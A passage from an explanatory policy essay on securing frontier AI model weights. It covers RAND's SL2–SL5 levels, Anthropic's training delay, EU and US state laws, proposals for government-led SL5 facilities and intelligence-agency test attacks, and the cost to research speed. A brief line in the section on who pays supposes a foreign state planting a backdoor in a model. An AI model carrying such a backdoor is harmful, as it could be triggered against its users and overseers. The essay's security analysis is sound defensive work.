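Other evidence fits the rating but doesn't prove it. In 2025, Thiergart placed most frontier companies between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, and in 2026 attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them broadly at SL3. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, had broken into OpenAI. Three people with an AI model are a much weaker opponent than an intelligence service. But RAND's levels concern the security of model weights, and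 a break-in elsewhere in the company doesn't show that the intruders could have reached the weights.

A few days before the Financial Times report, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, partly to improve the security of its weights. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes highly restricted computing clusters where the company now trains and runs its most sensitive models. Anthropic plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. It is also replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. This should reduce the risk from compromised packages like Axios, though the new code may have flaws that nobody outside the company will look for.

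Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but the number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were or how many remain. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. That commitment is more useful than the number, although Anthropic will still judge its own progress.

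### What companies have promised and what the law requires

Most AI companies' security promises are in safety frameworks that they write themselves. In 2025, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* compared some of these frameworks. Google DeepMind planned only Security Level 2 (SL2) for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI did not commit to any concrete security measure or benchmark, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies can revise these frameworks, so their current promises may differ.

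The European Union's AI Act legally requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the infrastructure they run on. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to comply. A company that signs it must say which attackers its defences should stop, including insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any others it expects. The code doesn't set a level like SL4 or SL5, so whether the company must defend against states depends largely on whether it says it expects them to attack. The company must also report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days.

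California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. It sets no minimum level of protection. As passed, it also requires developers to report a theft of weights only if the theft causes death or injury, so they might not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had quietly copied a model. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

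Federal guidance is weaker still. NIST's security publications, including its draft SP 800-239, don't bind private companies unless a law or contract adopts them. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works with developers mainly through voluntary agreements. RAND's SL3 standard is voluntary too. If its timetable of six to 12 months is realistic, a company just below SL3 could reach it in 2027, but no law clearly requires the company to do so or to go further.

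Two proposals would change this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for laws on risk assessment, testing and the pace of development. Under this proposal, regulators could block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in its protection, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have government agencies define hazard levels for models within six months and set the safeguards each level requires, an approach taken from the rules for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories.

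RAND's scale ranks attackers and the proposed hazard scale would rank models, so a regulator would need to connect the two, for instance by requiring SL4 for any model that could help design a biological weapon. Otherwise, a company could truthfully announce that it had reached SL3 and still have far too little protection for the model it was training.

### Why start years early

The SL5 Task Force wants SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029. A company can change a password policy in a day, but a shielded building, a new chip and a vetted workforce take much longer to put in place. If a chip maker needs three years to add a security feature, a company that asks for it in early 2027 will get it in early 2030, after that target. A company that waits until its models are clearly valuable enough for a state to target them in its top-priority operations will get the feature even later.

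Edouard Harris, who co-wrote a 2025 report on data-centre security, warned in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that companies could end up with dozens of "stranded assets", data centres that they can't bring up to the required level of security. According to the report, even the most advanced sites then under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, were probably vulnerable. A company could still use such sites to run its less sensitive models, but it might have nowhere safe to train its most sensitive one.

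Sella Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 report, wants the US government to lead a two-to-three-year national effort to develop the means of reaching SL5, and to decide later where to use them. Defence researchers would develop ways to check and rewrite insecure software, which is a large job because a leading AI company's code can run to billions of lines. The government would share some of its technology for detecting tampering with hardware. It would also trace where AI components come from and how they travel, to find places where someone could interfere with them.

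Nevo also proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every three months, with permission. They would use zero-days, physical break-ins, deception and employees' credentials, and companies would have to fix the critical weaknesses the agencies found. These attacks would test RAND's levels, which rest on expert judgement, in practice. They could clearly show that a company hadn't reached SL5, but they couldn't prove that it had.

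Nevo argues that having these tools doesn't by itself slow AI development. That is reasonable for research, but less so for buildings, because a company has to pay for thicker walls and shielding whether or not it ever uses them. It could also build the wrong thing, because the SL5 standard is still an early draft and it isn't settled whether separate sites will be able to train one model together. Until that is decided, the safest early steps are those that would be useful under several versions of the rules, such as asking chip makers for stronger protection, leaving space for shielding and choosing sites that guards can defend.

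### The cost in speed

Air gaps, stricter supply-chain rules and limits on employees' access would slow a company's research. Rosen favours stronger security but accepts that the slower pace has an economic cost, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. Some companies would see this as a reason to stay at SL3. If an American developer slowed down and a Chinese one didn't, the American developer might lose the lead that the extra security was meant to protect.

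Amodei says that leading US companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. Anthropic's six-week delay is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12% to 23% of the lead over China. A developer that slows down alone is therefore more likely to be overtaken by American competitors than by Chinese ones. Nevo calls this a race to the bottom. A rule that applied to every US developer would remove much of the problem, but it wouldn't affect developers in China.

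A company can also lose its lead through theft, and much more suddenly. Suppose a company is nine months ahead of China, and SL5 would slow it by two months but cut the chance of theft to 10%. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the company would keep an average of 6.3 months with SL5 (90% of seven months). Without SL5, it would keep the same average if the chance of theft were 30%, so in this example SL5 is worth the delay only if the chance is higher than that.

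Nobody knows the real chance, and some of RAND's experts would dispute the 10%. The example also treats the slowdown as a single delay. If the measures made research 10% slower permanently, the company would lose about 1.2 months every year. That favours strict protection for a few systems, with as few restrictions as possible on ordinary research. It also means that tools that speed up testing and signing code would improve the case for SL5 as much as stronger defences would.

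Amodei rejects a complete pause in AI development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he thinks companies need to slow down enough to work safely. This position is easier to defend if security improves during the slowdown. Otherwise, developers lose time while their models remain easy to steal.

### What a stolen lead is worth

SL5 can look like a poor investment if the US lead in AI is short. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), former White House AI adviser David Sacks puts the lead over China at six to nine months. A thief might therefore gain less than a year before Chinese developers had something similar. By then, anyone might be able to download an equivalent open model.

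Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra gives the same estimate but draws a different conclusion. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, he argues that a six-to-nine-month lead in cyber capabilities matters a great deal to national security. Chhabra has an interest in treating his company's lead as important, but readers don't have to trust him to accept the argument, because an attacker who can find flaws faster than defenders can fix them may do lasting damage in a few weeks.

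In December 2026, for example, the NSA said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although US officials added that the risk wasn't immediate and widespread. The agency also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A state that stole a way to break that encryption could start decrypting its collected data before the owners had switched to a safer method. The discovery might fit in a short document, so a company that guarded only its weights could still lose it.

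The estimated lead may also be wrong. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China might have very good models that it keeps private. If so, it would gain less from stealing an American one. American companies also have unreleased models, which could make the true lead longer. Other people doubt that China has enough computing power to compete at the frontier, despite its models' good test results. A shortage of computing power would limit how widely China could run a stolen model, but a few copies might be enough for an intelligence service.

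A short lead over open models lets companies save money. If an open model can do everything a company's older private model can, the company no longer needs to keep that model in a weight enclave. It can reserve the strictest protection for its newest models and any older ones with dangerous abilities that open models lack.

### Whether any defence can last

Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could hold off a leading state's top-priority operations. A model in daily use needs staff, electricity, repairs and suppliers, and a state can keep trying to get in through each of them. On this view, SL5 would be expensive and still fail to stop those operations.

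Often, though, the weights only have to stay secret until they lose most of their value. Suppose the chance of theft is 50% a year with ordinary security and 10% with SL5. Over three years, the chance of at least one theft is 87.5% with ordinary security and about 27% with SL5. If the model is valuable for only one year, the chance of a theft during that time is 10% with SL5. So a defence that would probably fail over a decade can be worth having if the weights only need protecting for a year.

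This reasoning applies less well to a model's danger than to its commercial value. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon could still do so after better models appeared. A thief could also keep the file and wait for a better way to use it. For such a model, even a 10% chance of theft a year may be too high, and the company might do better to delay training until its defences improve.

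SL5 would also help against less capable attackers. Most state operations are below the top class, and a state can run only a few top-priority operations. If a company's defences are strong enough to require one, the state has to give up another target or leave the company alone. Even imperfect SL5 would provide this benefit, but SL4 would provide some of it for less money. SL4 is probably a better immediate goal for most developers, as long as they don't construct buildings that would rule out SL5.

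### Secrecy and power

The more tightly a company guards a model, the fewer outsiders can find out what it does. Researchers in separate compartments may not know enough to notice a danger, and a rule against discussing their work could discourage them from reporting one. If only a few executives and officials know about a very capable system, they can use it without much opposition.

Independent evaluators could reduce this problem. Amodei wants them to have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. But at SL5, evaluators would have to pass the same vetting as employees and work under the same restrictions. Whichever did the vetting, the company or the government, could keep out people who were likely to criticise it.

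The 2026 hazard-level proposal would place dedicated examiners inside AI companies, as federal regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. Examiners would be harder to exclude if they had a legal right to enter and to report to more than one authority. They could report that a company had broken its safety rules without publishing anything a thief could use. Outside scientists would still have to take much of the examiners' work on trust, because they couldn't repeat the tests.

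Some security rules also limit the power of insiders. If sensitive operations on the weights require two people, a chief executive can't secretly copy a model or order one loyal engineer to change it. But the rule doesn't help if the company's leaders agree among themselves to misuse the model.

### Vetting by private companies

Vetting by private companies under SL5 is weak because they can't search intelligence files. Nevo suggests that CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out background investigations for the US government, develop screening for AI staff. He cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. Private companies run most US nuclear plants, and federal rules require them to screen people with unescorted access, including by checking FBI criminal records.

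The precedent shows that the government can help private employers without turning their staff into civil servants. But a criminal-record check wouldn't reveal a foreign intelligence officer with a clean record, so AI companies would need more help. Nevo accepts that giving them that help may require changes to employment law. Foreign specialists would also be difficult to investigate, because their records and former colleagues may be in countries that won't cooperate.

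### Who could pay and lead

Nevo gives two reasons why companies are unlikely to spend enough on security by themselves. First, a company that pays for strong security has less money and time to compete with rivals that don't. Second, much of the harm from an attack would fall on other people. For example, if a foreign state planted a backdoor in a model to use in a future war, the developer's profits might not suffer in peacetime.

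| Who leads | Who pays | What this adds | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies alone | Companies and their investors | Quick decisions by people who know the systems | Competition discourages spending; no access to secret intelligence |
| Companies with government support | Companies pay for their own sites; taxpayers fund vetting, research and test attacks | Help that companies can't buy | May need new laws; companies could accept help without improving enough |
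| Government-owned facilities | Mostly taxpayers | Military protection, counterintelligence and shared sites | Very expensive; more state control over models |

Nevo puts the cost of building full-scale SL5 facilities at "tens of billions" of dollars, but doesn't break the figure down or say how many facilities it would buy. There seems to be no detailed public estimate for bringing one existing company up to SL5. Such an estimate would have to include lost research time as well as construction. If 1,000 researchers each cost $1 million a year and lost a fifth of their working time, the lost time would cost $200 million a year. The revenue lost by releasing a model several months late could be far greater.

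The government could start by spending much less. Nevo recommends studying whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, including whether existing sites could be adapted, and then building small pilot centres that run finished models but don't train them. The pilots would do sensitive work for government customers and, in an emergency, house models found after training to need stronger protection. RAND's secure inference design has a similar purpose. A pilot would also produce real figures for costs and delays, which the debate over SL5 badly lacks.

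If the pilots worked, Nevo would have the Defense or Energy Department lead construction of the full-scale facilities. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories. Several developers could share guards and counterintelligence staff. But a shared site would hold several companies' weights, so one successful spy or saboteur could do more damage. Rival companies would also have to trust that their secrets stayed separate.

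Government support for company-owned sites avoids some of these problems. Rosen thinks developers need classified threat assessments and specialised help from the government. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA, says the companies themselves "should frankly be required to do a lot more". These views are compatible, because the government could provide vetting and run test attacks on the condition that companies met a fixed level of security by a fixed date. The companies could pay for their own buildings.

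Ownership also affects who decides what a model may do. Anthropic could refuse the Defense Department's terms in February 2026 because the department needed its agreement. If the government owned the only building where a company could legally train its best model, the company would find it much harder to refuse.
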